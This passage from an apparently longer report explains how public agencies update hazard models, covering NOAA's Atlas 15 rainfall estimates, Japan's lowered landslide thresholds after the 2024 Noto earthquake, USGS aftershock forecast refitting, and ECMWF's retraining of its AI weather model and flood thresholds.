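where G is the global temperature anomaly and b is the local change in extreme rain per degree of warming. Setting b to zero gives the stationary model. For one-hour storms with a 1% yearly chance, the new estimates differ from those of Atlas 14 by up to 20%.

Statisticians must estimate the extra parameter, b, from the same short records, in which a few wet years near the end can look like a trend. Combining records from several stations reduces this risk.

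For Volume 2, NOAA will multiply the Volume 1 estimates by adjustment factors from climate models. If a model's 100-year rainfall grows by 15% between the present and a warmer future, a Volume 1 estimate of 7 inches becomes 8.05 inches. Using a ratio cancels some of the model's error, because a model that is 20% too dry in both periods still gives the right factor. It does not correct for error that changes as the climate warms. NOAA's form for reviewers includes projections for global warming of 1.5 to 5°C, and the agency leaves users to decide how to apply its estimates. A city that adopts them must therefore choose its own future baseline.

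The record's end date also matters. Smith's June 2025 slides describe Atlas 15 as based on data through 2023. Unless NOAA has since extended the record, the atlas will leave out the Texas storms of 2025 and 2026.

### Who pays for the atlas, and what stopped it

Congress funded Atlas 15 through the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law. This was the first direct federal funding for an update, according to US Harbors' *Update to U.S. Precipitation Frequency Standards Now Accounts for Climate Trends* (2024), but NOAA describes it as "one-time", so it will not pay for the next update. A separate law, the FLOODS Act of December 2022, authorises a permanent programme that would update the estimates at least once every ten years, according to a NOAA flyer.

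In spring 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees NOAA, ordered a review of Volume 2. A Weather Service spokeswoman, Erica Grow Cei, said the aim was to put research money to the best use. Ed Clark, who directed NOAA's National Water Center until he retired that April, said the research was almost complete and the remaining cost was "not a large price tag", according to the Daily Herald's *NOAA was developing tool to help communities prepare for extreme rainfall*. By 13 June, Smith was promising only one volume in slides. WGCU's *Extreme rainfall* (2025) dates the official halt to 10 July, six days after floods in Texas that killed at least 135 people.

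*Good news for engineers* (American Society of Civil Engineers, 2025) reports that the department let the work continue about a week later, after a public outcry. NOAA then confirmed that it would produce both volumes. Accounts of the delay range from that week to the "months" that officials described to The Washington Post, whose report the Daily Herald reprinted, probably because the sources counted from different stages of the review. Work on Volume 1 continued throughout. The dispute affected only the part that relies on climate projections, and an official with no role in the statistics was able to stop that part.

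The schedule has since slipped. NOAA first planned to release preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states in 2025, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' article *After Brief Delay, NOAA’s Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*. In its May 2026 progress report, NOAA expected to release them by September 2026. NOAA must then hold a 60-day public review and revise the estimates. For its east coast revision of Atlas 14, the agency completed the review by September 2025 and planned to publish about a year later. On a similar timetable, the final Atlas 15 figures would arrive well into 2027. Until then, Atlas 14 remains the national standard.

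### The disaster database that NOAA gave up

NOAA's data centre also kept a database of every US weather and climate disaster since 1980 that cost at least $1 billion after adjusting for inflation. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would stop updating the database, and it archived the figures through 2024. Climate Central, a non-profit research group, hired Adam Smith, the scientist who had led the work, and relaunched the database that October.

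Anyone who had fitted a damage model to the old figures still had them, but for several months had no source of new events compiled the same way. The work resumed largely because the person who knew the method moved to Climate Central, which can continue it but, unlike a public agency, has no official mandate to do so.

The inventory's $1 billion threshold also affects what a model can learn from it. A flood that ruins a poor town may fall far below the threshold, while a hailstorm over an expensive suburb exceeds it. The number of entries can also rise because people have built more houses in the path of storms. The inventory is therefore useful for estimating losses, but a poor basis for deciding how much rain should trigger a flood warning.

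### Fewer observations and more AI

In late 2025 NOAA put a set of AI weather models into operation. One of them produces a 16-day forecast with 0.3% of the computing power that the agency's main physical model uses, according to Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. The AI forecasts also need weather balloons, buoys and satellites, and using less computing power does not reduce the cost of those.

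Former NOAA officials argue that the agency is cutting back on those observations just as it comes to rely on them more. Monica Medina, NOAA's principal deputy undersecretary from 2009 to 2012, told The Guardian in May 2026 that AI needs ample data but that "we're going in the wrong direction". The newspaper cited a White House proposal to cut NOAA's budget by 40%, though with a modest increase for the Weather Service, and reports that staff cuts had reduced balloon launches. Chris Gloninger, a forensic meteorologist, said that developers had trained the AI models "on a climate that no longer exists" and that conventional models had done better in forecasting a blizzard in the north-eastern United States in February 2026.

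Cei replied for the Weather Service that there was "a wealth of weather data collected each day" from satellites, balloons, buoys and land stations. She also said the AI models supplemented the physical ones and did not replace them. The NOAA administrator has separately pointed to drones and new satellite data, according to Rigzone's *NOAA Predicts 2026 Atlantic Hurricane Activity* (2026).

Cei's reply does not rebut the claim of a decline, because the agency can collect a great deal of data and still collect less than before. But the critics have not measured how much the cuts have reduced forecast accuracy, and one blizzard is not enough to show it. They also combine two kinds of damage that happen at different speeds. A missing balloon sounding can weaken tomorrow's forecast from either a physical or an AI model, because both start from the current state of the atmosphere, but it does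 not change an AI model that is already trained. The damage to training builds up over years, as the archive for the next model becomes thinner, and it would be greatest for the recent conditions that developers most need to represent.

### Training data from a few public centres

NOAA's AI models also depend on the agency's older ones. Daryl Kleist, deputy director of its modelling centre, told Jacobs that much of the AI models' skill came from training on analysis data, which came mainly from physical models. Most other AI weather models are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. Forecasters around the world therefore depend on data kept by a few public centres, and most have no say in those centres' decisions.

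A national service can correct errors in its climate normals itself, because it holds the station records and does the calculation. Anyone can download the ERA5 reanalysis and compare it with local gauges, but remaking it would take ECMWF's software, a supercomputer and the original observations. If forecasters in Malawi find that ERA5 has too little rain over one valley, they can report the problem, and ECMWF decides whether to fix it in a later version. Models already trained on ERA5 keep the error until someone retrains them. If a company has added private data to the training set, the national service may be unable to inspect those data.

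These errors are likely to be largest where gauges and radar are scarce, because a reanalysis relies more on its physical model there. Many of the countries that still need early warning systems have few gauges and little radar coverage.

Shared training data also makes agreement between models less reassuring. Suppose five AI models all forecast 80 millimetres of rain for a district where the reanalysis has understated heavy rain for decades. All five learned from that record, so their forecasts may all be too low, though a forecaster may treat them as independent. A well-kept local gauge gives the forecaster an independent check. If the service also shares the gauge's readings, the centre can use them in the next reanalysis.

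## Lowering thresholds by rule after the 2024 Noto earthquake

After the earthquake of 1 January 2024 on the Noto Peninsula, Japanese authorities lowered their landslide thresholds in 34 municipalities. An earthquake can weaken a slope in under a minute, and there is then no record of how the weakened slope responds to rain. The authorities therefore multiply their ordinary thresholds by a fraction they agreed on years earlier, and restore the ordinary values once they judge that the danger has passed. The lowered value is a provisional threshold, which stays in use until evidence allows a permanent one.

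### The critical line

Japan's landslide warning combines the rainfall of the past 60 minutes, which shows how hard it is raining now, with the soil water index, which shows how wet the ground already is. The Japan Meteorological Agency calculates the index by running the rainfall through a model of three stacked tanks with holes that let the water drain slowly. The more water the tanks hold, the higher the index. A cloudburst on dry ground produces a high hourly figure and a low index, while three days of steady rain do the opposite. The agency uses the same tank settings for the whole country, although they come from a granite mountain catchment, so the index probably suits some soils better than others.

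Officials plot past rain on a graph, with the soil water index on the horizontal axis and the 60-minute rainfall on the vertical. A radial basis function network, which is a simple neural network, turns these points into a smooth surface. In its common Gaussian form, the height of the surface at a point x is

f(x) = Σ wᵢ exp(−‖x − cᵢ‖² / 2r²)

Each cᵢ is the centre of a bell-shaped bump, r sets the bumps' width, and training determines the weights wᵢ. The surface is close to 1 where harmless rain is common and falls towards 0 where it is rare. Each contour of the surface is a possible threshold. In *Establishment of technology to support sediment disaster warning information*, the National Institute for Land and Infrastructure Management (NILIM), a government research body, gives the example of the 0.1 contour, which rain is likely to cross once every three to four years. Researchers chose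 one contour, called the critical line, by comparing how many past landslides each contour would have caught and how many needless warnings it would have triggered.

The network is trained mainly on records of rain that did not cause a landslide. Osanai, Shimizu and colleagues (2010), in *Japanese early-warning for debris flows and slope failures using rainfall indices*, explain that many landslide records lack a precise time and place, whereas harmless rain is plentiful and well measured. This makes the method practical where landslides are rare, but the network contains very little information about the strength of the slopes. An earthquake changes how much rain it takes to cause a landslide but leaves the existing training data unchanged, so officials who retrained the network the next morning would get the same threshold line.

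During a storm, the two measurements trace a path across the graph. Under the system in force in 2024, the authorities issued a landslide warning when the forecast for the next two hours crossed the critical line. The warning covers debris flows and clusters of slope failures, but the agency (2023) excludes deep-seated landslides because they are too hard to predict.

NILIM devised the method for drawing the line, and the land ministry advises the prefectures on how to use it. Each prefecture is responsible for setting and operating its own line, which it reviews with the agency's local observatory. The prefecture and the agency issue the warning jointly.

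### The 2013 rule

Japanese officials were lowering thresholds after earthquakes before they had a standard rule for it. Japan's intensity scale measures shaking at a given place and runs from 0 to 7, with levels 5 and 6 each split into lower and upper. According to Nomura and Okamoto (2013), in *Assessing Slope Failure in Earthquakes and Rainfall Thresholds for Evacuation*, officials used 70 to 80% of the ordinary threshold where shaking reached 5-upper, and 50 to 60% where it reached 6-lower or higher. Nomura and Okamoto checked these values against about half a year of rain and landslides after the great earthquake of March 2011.

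The present rule dates from an official notice of 15 May 2013 and makes smaller cuts. Nishiuchi, Ikura and colleagues explain in *A Study of Lowering Landslide Warning Thresholds After Large Earthquakes* that, as a guide, officials lower the threshold to 80% of its normal level after shaking of intensity 5-upper and to 70% after 6-lower or more. The cut applies to the whole municipality that recorded the shaking. Before restoring the normal threshold, officials must consider how much rain has fallen since the earthquake and how many slopes have failed.

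Suppose the ordinary threshold on the soil water index is 100, and the hourly rain stays constant so that only the index matters. Shaking of 5-upper lowers the threshold to 80, and shaking of 6-lower lowers it to 70. A storm brings the index to 40 at 10 a.m. and then adds 10 every hour, so it reaches 70 at 1 p.m., 80 at 2 p.m. and 100 at 4 p.m. If the two-hour forecasts are perfect, the authorities issue the warning at 2 p.m. with the ordinary threshold, at noon with the 80% threshold and at 11 a.m. with the 70% threshold, so residents gain up to three hours.

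In a weaker storm that peaks at 75, only the 70% threshold leads to a warning. That warning may save lives if the damaged slope now fails at 72, but it is a false alarm if the slope is as strong as before. Nobody knows which is true on the day after an earthquake, and the rule is to warn anyway.

### What each body changed in 2024

The earthquake struck at 4:10 p.m. on 1 January. Shaking reached 7, the highest level on Japan's seismic intensity scale, in the city of Wajima and the town of Shika. That same day the land ministry and the agency (2024) announced lower landslide thresholds in four prefectures "for the time being". Ishikawa, the worst-hit prefecture, and the agency's Kanazawa observatory (2024) lowered thresholds to 70% of their usual levels in seven municipalities and to 80% in seven others. The agency (2024) also lowered the thresholds for heavy-rain warnings, which it issues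 without the prefectures, to the same percentages.

Threshold changes for other hazards took longer. On 9 January the agency (2024) cut its flood thresholds to 70% of their usual levels in the seven Ishikawa municipalities with the strongest shaking. There had been many landslides, and debris in the river channels could make rivers overflow after less rain than usual.

On 1 April 2024, Ishikawa prefecture lowered the reference water levels on nine rivers by one step because the earthquake had cracked and sunk their banks (Ishikawa prefecture, 2024). The level at which mayors would normally evacuate elderly residents became the level for evacuating everyone. In July, the observatory lowered its storm-surge thresholds by 20 centimetres in two municipalities with damaged sea defences.

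On 23 May, the prefecture and the observatory also changed the ordinary landslide line for the first time since 2007. They explained (2024) that more than 15 years of new data on rain and landslides had accumulated. The 14 municipalities kept their reduced thresholds, which were now 70% or 80% of the new line.

The effect was large. The Kanazawa observatory (2024) published old and new values for its heavy-rain warning, which uses the soil water index and normally precedes the landslide warning. It sets a value for each square kilometre and published the lowest in each municipality. The 70% figures below are calculated from those published values by multiplication.

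| Municipality | Ordinary value before 23 May | 70% of it | Ordinary value from 23 May | 70% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wajima | 86 | 60 | 121 | 85 |
| Anamizu | 91 | 64 | 128 | 90 |
| Suzu | 91 | 64 | 143 | 100 |
| Noto town | 88 | 62 | 143 | 100 |

In Wajima, the lowered threshold after 23 May was almost the same as the ordinary threshold before the earthquake, and in Suzu and Noto town it was higher. The percentages used to lower the thresholds had not changed, but a heavy-rain warning in Suzu now required an index 57% higher than in April.

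The new line may still be better than the 2007 line, which may have been far too cautious even before it was cut to 70%. Officials expected the revision to make warnings more accurate. But most of the new data must come from before the earthquake, so they show how intact slopes behave. Because the lowered threshold is a fraction of the line, the revision removed most or all of the extra caution, measured against the old values, less than five months after the earthquake weakened the ground.

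### The storms of July and September 2024

The severe test came on 21 September 2024, when bands of intense rain formed over the north of the peninsula. Some places received more than 500 millimetres in three days, over twice the normal total for September. The Cabinet Office's account lists 16 deaths in Ishikawa and floods on 28 rivers. Floodwater also entered temporary housing for earthquake survivors.

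In *Warning Methods for Landslides Caused by Rain After an Earthquake*, Kosugi, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the rain for every square kilometre of the peninsula. They used thresholds from the prefecture and the agency to map where the rain would have crossed the critical line at 100, 90, 80 and 70% of the line's ordinary value, then compared the maps with recorded landslides.

Most of the landslides were in the north, where rainfall exceeded even the ordinary threshold. In one part of Wajima, it crossed that threshold at 9 a.m. on 21 September, and witnesses saw debris moving shortly after. A lower threshold could have brought an earlier warning there, but the ordinary one was enough to catch the event. Further south, some landslides occurred where rainfall stayed below the ordinary threshold. The mapped warning area grew as the researchers lowered the threshold, and at 70%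 it included every recorded site. A resident also told the researchers about a slope failure in Anamizu that was missing from the prefecture's report. Rainfall there was also between the ordinary and 70% thresholds.

This supports the 70% rule, but the test was easy to pass. A low enough threshold will cover any set of landslides, and Kosugi and colleagues do not report how much of the area above the lowered threshold had no landslides. The storm was also the largest since at least 2006 at the two sites they examined in detail.

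The results were less favourable for smaller storms in July. On 20 July a slope failed in Anamizu and a debris flow occurred in Shika, and on 24 July two slopes failed in Wajima. At all four sites the rain stayed below even the 70% line. In Anamizu it reached only advisory level, which ranks below a warning.

Whether the system failed in these cases depends on what it is meant to cover. The landslide warning is for debris flows and clusters of slope failures, and Kosugi and colleagues accept that isolated slope failures may fall outside it. They also note that the prefecture described the Shika event as an outflow of sediment. But in Anamizu, a 10-metre-wide strip of hillside collapsed behind a house. The debris stopped short of the building and nobody was hurt, but they think people there arguably should have evacuated.

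### Rain beyond anything since the earthquake

At all four July sites, the rain exceeded anything the slope had received since the earthquake. Kosugi and colleagues therefore suggest treating such rain as a signal for caution and evacuation. A slope has already withstood any combination of hourly rain and soil water that has occurred since the earthquake, but it is unknown whether it will withstand a new one.

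The slope in the earlier example has an ordinary threshold of 100 and a provisional threshold of 70. If the highest index since the earthquake is 55, and the hourly rain is again constant, the signal comes when the index passes 55, well before it reaches 70. If the slope has already withstood an index of 90, the signal comes only when the index passes 90. The method doesn't require an estimate of how much the earthquake weakened the ground, because each storm tests it.

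The method would also produce many warnings at first, when the record is short and easily broken. If ten similar storms follow an earthquake in random order, about three of them will set a new record on average, and most of those will come early. Later the method would produce too few warnings. After the September storm, some places would get the signal only in rain heavier than any since 2006, even if that storm had opened new cracks. The same problem would follow a strong aftershock unless officials restarted the record. The method is therefore more useful alongside a lowered threshold than as a replacement for one.

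Kosugi and colleagues call their results uncertain. They did not check whether the rain crossed each line before or after the slope failed, so a line crossed an hour after the collapse would still count as a success on their maps. They also used hourly rainfall, although ten-minute data would show short bursts better, and the landslide reports were preliminary.

### What remains after the 2026 reform

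The prefecture and the observatory had promised to study rain and landslides after the earthquake and to change the provisional thresholds if necessary. They first scaled back the scheme on 29 May 2025, when they returned eight municipalities to the ordinary threshold (2025), raised Shika and Nanao from 70% to 80%, and kept Wajima, Suzu, Anamizu and Noto town at 70%.

The changes from the next review took effect at 1 p.m. on 28 May 2026, together with Japan's new five-level warnings. The prefecture and the observatory (2026) ended the reduction in Wajima, Noto town, Anamizu, Shika and Nanao and raised Suzu's threshold from 70% to 80%, after considering the rain and landslides so far and the results of inspections in landslide hazard zones.

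Provisional thresholds therefore remained in use after the reform, but in Ishikawa only Suzu still had one for landslides when the prefecture met local officials on 3 June 2026. Suzu's 80% now applies to the new Level 4 landslide danger warning and to the two levels below it. The observatory (2026) uses the same threshold for Level 3 as for Level 4, but the agency's landslide risk map (2026) shows Level 3 when the forecast reaches that threshold within three hours and Level 4 when it does so within two. In steady rain, this gives residents who need longer to evacuate only one extra hour.

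The agency's other reductions ended on the same day. The observatory restored the ordinary flood thresholds (2026) in all seven municipalities after considering the state of river repairs. It replaced the provisional storm-surge thresholds (2026) with new values that account for the current sea defences. The prefecture had said in 2024 that it would raise the river reference levels again once the banks were repaired.

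Shika was among the municipalities under a Level 5 heavy-rain warning on 27 August 2026, three months after its landslide threshold returned to normal. Any landslides there will be early evidence on whether the threshold was raised back too soon.

### Advantages and costs of a fixed rule

The rule's main advantage is speed. Officials decided in 2013 how far to lower the threshold, so in an emergency they only need to know how strong the shaking was. On 6 January 2026 an earthquake struck Shimane prefecture at 10:18 a.m., and the land ministry's list of lowered thresholds (2026) for that day already included four nearby municipalities. The correction is also easy to check, because anyone who knows the ordinary threshold can do the multiplication.

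The prefecture and the observatory still have to confer before they set a provisional threshold. That leaves room for judgement, but it is clear who must decide and who must explain the decision. Residents can question both bodies about the July failures, for example.

This simple rule applies the same reduction across a municipality, even if it contains both loose sediment and solid rock. NILIM studied 149 cases and found little need for lower thresholds in southwestern Japan or where there were few strong aftershocks. It found that thresholds needed lowering to 70 or 80% of normal where aftershocks were frequent, sediment was loose or certain kinds of ground held a lot of water. NILIM cautions that the data were limited. Authorities have continued to apply the cuts in the southwest, including in municipalities in Kagoshima, Kumamoto and Shimane that are on the ministry's list for 5 February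 2026.

The rule also has no further reduction for slopes that several earthquakes have weakened. Suzu's threshold had been at 70% since an earthquake in June 2022, and it stayed there after shaking of 6-upper hit the city in May 2023 and again in January 2024.

False alarms are the least examined part of the method. Nakajima and Takiguchi of NILIM write in *Verification of How Provisional Landslide Warning Thresholds Operate After Earthquakes* that frequent warnings have become a problem in areas with lowered thresholds. Evaluations have generally measured whether the warnings covered every landslide after an earthquake, including isolated ones that the system was not meant to catch. This favours ever lower thresholds. Nakajima and Takiguchi propose counting only the kinds of landslide that the warning is for, then measuring the share of them that occurred during a warning and the share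 of warnings with no such landslide. They would compare both figures with those from areas with ordinary thresholds.

On that basis, the July failures might not count as misses and the rule would look more successful, though it could also look worse if most of the additional warnings turned out to be needless. Part of the burden of needless warnings fell on residents who had already spent months in shelters. According to the Cabinet Office, some people in Noto said during the September storm that they did not want to return to a shelter.

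The lack of a fixed end date has had both advantages and drawbacks. In NILIM's cases, there was little need for a lower threshold after 191 days, apparently counted from the last strong aftershock. If officials had limited the Noto reductions to 191 days from the main earthquake, they would have expired on 10 July 2024, ten weeks before the storm in which the lower threshold covered the southern landslides. But without a limit, temporary reductions can last a long time. Suzu's threshold was at 70% for almost four years, and the first review that eased the Noto landslide reductions took effect 17 months after the earthquake.

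A compulsory review before each rainy season would be safer than an expiry date. The lower threshold would stay in force until officials decided otherwise, but they would have to publish their reasons for keeping it, along with the number of false alarms. Ishikawa's changes in May 2025 and May 2026 followed roughly this timetable, although the prefecture and the observatory had promised only to revise the thresholds "as necessary".

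## Who updates the model: automatic refitting, analysts and outside developers

Under Japan's rule for landslide thresholds, officials decided years in advance how much to lower the thresholds, and if a storm shows that the reduction was wrong, it still stays in place until the next review. Aftershock forecasters can learn much faster because a large earthquake may set off hundreds of smaller ones within days, and each one is evidence of how many more to expect. USGS therefore has software refit its aftershock model on a schedule, while its scientists monitor the process and can intervene.

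Developers of AI weather models retrain them in larger steps, months or years apart, and everyone who uses the forecasts must adapt to each new version. Public bodies may also use a company's model that they cannot change, as US health officials did with Google Flu Trends.

### Aftershock forecasts that refit themselves

USGS posts an aftershock forecast after earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in the contiguous United States, and magnitude 5 or more in other US states and territories. Each forecast covers the next day, week, month and year, and gives either the likely number of aftershocks above a certain magnitude or the chance of at least one.

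The standard model dates from 1989. It gives the rate R of aftershocks of at least magnitude M, at a time T after a mainshock of magnitude Mmain:

R = 10^(a + b(Mmain − M)) × (T + c)^(−p)

The parameter a, the productivity, sets how many aftershocks a mainshock of a given size produces. The parameter b describes how quickly the number of aftershocks falls as magnitude rises, p describes how quickly it falls with time, and c is a short delay before the decline begins. If b is 1, aftershocks of magnitude 4 or more are ten times as common as those of magnitude 5 or more. If p is 1, there are about ten times as many aftershocks on the first day as on the tenth.

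Just after an earthquake there is almost no data to fit these parameters to, so USGS starts with values from past sequences in similar tectonic regions. Page, van der Elst and colleagues (2016), in *Three ingredients for Improved global aftershock forecasts*, found that average productivity differs between regions by almost a factor of ten, and estimated how much productivity varies between sequences. USGS therefore starts with a bell curve of possible values for a, P_generic(a).

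Under the USGS (2021) schedule, the software makes its first calculation 10 minutes after the mainshock and issues the forecast 10 minutes later. It repeats the calculation at 30 minutes, 50 minutes and two hours, still with the regional values. From four hours onwards it also uses the aftershocks recorded so far, running four times on the first day, then daily for two weeks, every three days until day 28 and weekly from day 35. The last of the 75 forecasts comes on day 365.

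The update follows Bayes' rule, as USGS explains:

P_Bayes(a) = P_generic(a) × L(a) ÷ Σᵢ P_generic(aᵢ) L(aᵢ)

Here L(a) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed aftershocks if a were the true value. The sum runs over all possible values and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a has only three possible values, each about 0.3 higher than the last, so that each step doubles the expected number of aftershocks. The three values correspond to 5, 10 and 20 expected aftershocks in the first four hours, and their probabilities, based on past sequences in the region, are 25%, 50% and 25%. If 18 aftershocks occur, the probability of the highest value rises to 86%, the probability of the middle value falls to 14%, and the probability of the lowest falls almost to zero. The expected number of aftershocks in any later period rises by about 65% without anyone having to make a decision.

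USGS usually updates only the parameter *a*, because fitting several parameters to a single sequence can give unstable results. The earthquake count may also be too low, because in the first hours there can be too many earthquakes for the network to locate, and the catalogue misses the smaller ones.

Schneider, Barall and colleagues (2025), in *User-Centered Evaluation of the Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts*, tested the updating on simulated sequences. Updated forecasts were more accurate and had narrower ranges than those that kept the regional values, but they also tended to underpredict more. Search and rescue teams may care most about underprediction, while engineers waiting for aftershocks to end before inspecting buildings may prefer it to overprediction. The results are preliminary, and the simulated catalogues had no missing aftershocks, which are one of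 the main difficulties in a real emergency.

Most forecasts go out automatically, so analysts supervise them and have to work out which sequences need their attention. Paris and Michael (2023), in *An interactive viewer to improve operational aftershock forecasts*, describe software that plots the number of aftershocks against the number the model predicted, compares past forecasts with what happened and shows how the parameters have changed over time. Analysts may issue a manual forecast when they change the smallest magnitude they consider fully recorded, or when a sequence is dying away unusually fast or slowly. In the second case they also fit p, and the forecast uses values from the current sequence alone.

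USGS released a new version of the analysts' software in August 2026. It lets analysts adjust parameters, choose forecasting options, send commands to the servers and send out forecasts (Barall, 2026, *New Analyst GUI For Operational Aftershock Forecasting*).

### Puerto Rico and the limits of refitting

The standard model assumes that the mainshock triggers all the aftershocks. This works poorly when large aftershocks trigger many of their own, as they did in south-western Puerto Rico.

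The sequence began in late December 2019. *Assessment of the Aftershock Probability Estimates* reports that an early USGS forecast gave a 1% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.0. A magnitude 5.8 earthquake followed on 6 January 2020 and a magnitude 6.4 the next day. There was reason to doubt the regional starting values, because the classification behind them places the northern Caribbean plate boundary among stable oceanic regions. The earthquakes alone do not prove that the 1% was wrong, since an event with that probability should happen about once in a hundred such forecasts.

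On 11 January, the day of a magnitude 5.9 aftershock, USGS switched to an epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model. van der Elst, Michael and Hardebeck (2021), in *A Prospective Evaluation of a Publicly Released ETAS Aftershock Forecast*, explain that by then it had become clear how productive the sequence was. In a simple form, the ETAS model is

R = Σᵢ 10^(a + b(Mᵢ − M)) × (T − Tᵢ + c)^(−p)

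where Mᵢ and Tᵢ are the magnitude and time of each earthquake so far. Every earthquake adds its own declining series of aftershocks, so the forecast jumps after a large one. Automatic refitting could not have produced this change. It could raise a in the old formula, but that formula had no term for the aftershocks of an aftershock. Scientists had to recognise that the model was the wrong kind and replace it.

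*Potential Duration of Aftershocks of the 2020 Southwestern Puerto Rico Earthquake* (van der Elst, Hardebeck and Michael, 2020) gives a range of estimates based on two sets of parameters. The chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more within a year would stay above 25% for between three months and three years. The paper also warns that these estimates might need revision if the aftershock sequence changed.

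Van der Elst, Hardebeck and colleagues (2022) report in *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of the U.S. Geological Survey public aftershock forecast* that the new model did well in its first year and improved substantially on the old one. In *A Three-Year Update on the Performance of the USGS Aftershock Forecasts*, van der Elst, Hardebeck and Michael (2023) report that after three years, close to 95% of the aftershock counts had fallen within the forecasts' 95% ranges.

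These evaluations also found that the parameters drifted. Large aftershocks became rarer relative to small ones as the sequence went on, contrary to the general rule on USGS's public page that aftershocks become less frequent with time but not smaller. The model captured this decline only in part, and a model that misses it will forecast too many large aftershocks later in the sequence. The 2021 evaluation suggests that some of the drift may come from changes to the seismic network and catalogue after the earthquake. Part of the apparent change in the hazard may therefore reflect a change in how well scientists could record aftershocks, and automatic refitting cannot separate the two effects.

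USGS is developing a system that would combine the ETAS model with Bayesian updating, according to *Evaluating the Forecasting Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts* (Schneider, Barall and colleagues, 2025). The system would make the 2020 switch unnecessary in a similar sequence, but analysts would still have to watch for other patterns that the formula does not cover.

### Retraining an AI weather model

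A weather model with millions of parameters cannot be refitted every few hours in the same way, so its training data end at a cut-off date. ECMWF's AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), entered full service on 25 February 2025. Its developers had trained it on the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2022. They then fine-tuned it by training it further on a smaller, more relevant dataset, ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* by Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025). The whole training took about three days on a supercomputer. In an update, preparing the data and testing the result take longer than the training.

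Changes in the model's input can do more damage than an old cut-off date, because the physics of the atmosphere has not changed since 2022. Soon after its launch, AIFS began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a fault that staff nicknamed "rain pox". Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, gives two causes. A new version of ECMWF's physical system had altered the soil moisture values that each forecast starts from, and AIFS had learned a false link from soil moisture to rain, when the main effect is that rain wets the soil.

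The false link did little visible harm as long as soil moisture values resembled those in the training data. ECMWF corrected the faulty starting values and retrained the model with less weight on soil moisture. It released the retrained model, AIFS 1.1, on 27 August 2025. Either repair alone might have removed the blobs, but retraining also reduced the risk that another change in soil moisture would bring them back.

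The next upgrade of the physical system, Cycle 50r1, brought new ocean and sea-ice models. This time ECMWF checked the effect on AI models in advance. In *Farewell to the external AI models*, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) compared forecasts that started from the old and new analyses over two months. The physical model improved. Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet performed about as well as before, but Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and AIFS 1.1 got worse. Developers had fine-tuned only those three. Fine-tuning gives the best forecasts while the analysis stays the same, but it makes a model more sensitive to changes in the analysis.

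ECMWF had only five months of trial data from the new system to prepare AIFS version 2. Its developers first tried a final round of training on those data alone. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that the model either fitted the five months too closely or failed to learn the new conditions, depending on how strongly each example changed it. Mixing the trial data with several years of older analyses worked better. Temperatures near the surface of the Arctic remained a weak point, probably because December was the only winter month in the trial data. As after the Noto earthquake, the correction was most urgent when there were fewest data from the new conditions.

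### Who decides, and what notice users get

ECMWF controls both AIFS and the physical system that supplies its starting conditions, so it could replace both on the same day, 12 May 2026. NOAA also runs its own AI models, AIGFS and AIGEFS, and can decide when to retrain them. Google's researchers decide when to retrain Google's models, and they have moved on from GraphCast to newer ones. ECMWF had been running outside models experimentally since 2023, and by early 2026 these were GraphCast, Aurora, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet. It stopped running them on the day of the upgrade, partly because of the loss of performance and partly because they were out of date.

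Ben Bouallègue and colleagues warn that other organisations that fine-tune models on ECMWF's analysis should expect similar effects. A national service may therefore have to retrain its AI model because of a decision it had no part in, even if its own software and the local weather have not changed.

ECMWF ran the new physical system alongside the old one and sent out the first test forecasts from 18 February 2026, almost 12 weeks before the change, according to its *IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase* (2026). It also held webinars and, in its *Confirmation* (2026), reminded users that the upgrade could "critically impact" their processing chains.

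The useful notice was shorter for the AI forecasts. ECMWF told users to examine test data only from 14 April onwards, because earlier data might not be representative. That left four weeks, which is enough to check whether a program can read the new files but far too short to show how the new version handles a rare flood. Recomputing a flood threshold requires forecasts for many past years.

### Why flood thresholds belong to one model version

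GloFAS and its European counterpart, the European Flood Awareness System (EFAS), have to do this for every river they cover. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre develops their hydrological model with ECMWF, which runs both systems under contract. The model uses forecasts of rain and temperature to predict river flow. EFAS software then maps the places where the flow may exceed a level reached on average once every 2, 5 or 20 years. Duty forecasters study the maps and notify the authorities registered for the affected region.

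To set these thresholds, the operators run the model over several past decades, take the highest simulated flow of each year and fit an extreme-value distribution to those peaks. Every threshold therefore depends on the model version as well as the river.

Suppose a river's yearly peaks in the old version follow a Gumbel distribution with a location of 1,000 cubic metres per second and a scale of 200. The 20-year threshold is then 1,594. If the new version simulates every flow 15% higher, its 20-year threshold is 1,833. If the operator forgets to replace the old threshold, the new version will exceed it about once every seven years. Users will get nearly three times as many "20-year" warnings, although the river has not changed.

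A new version usually comes with a new reference period. ECMWF's *GloFAS v2.0 reanalysis and initialisation run* gives 1981 to 2017 as the period for the version 2.0 thresholds, and its *GloFAS v2.1 reanalysis and initialisation run* gives 1979 to 2018 for version 2.1. Version 4 used 1980 to 2022. When a threshold rises between versions, the cause may be the new model or a few wet years at the end of the record. The operators could separate the two effects by running the new model over the old period and comparing the results, which would show a local agency whether the baseline had really shifted.

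The underlying model also changes as more data come in. The developers fitted version 4 to data from 1,996 river gauges and indirectly estimated the parameters for rivers without usable gauges. They used 5,230 gauges for version 5, which they planned to release in 2026, according to *A multi-purpose modelling framework for improved prediction of hydrological extremes* (Grimaldi, Salamon and colleagues, 2026). A country that shares its gauge records can therefore influence how the model represents its rivers, even though it cannot change the model itself.

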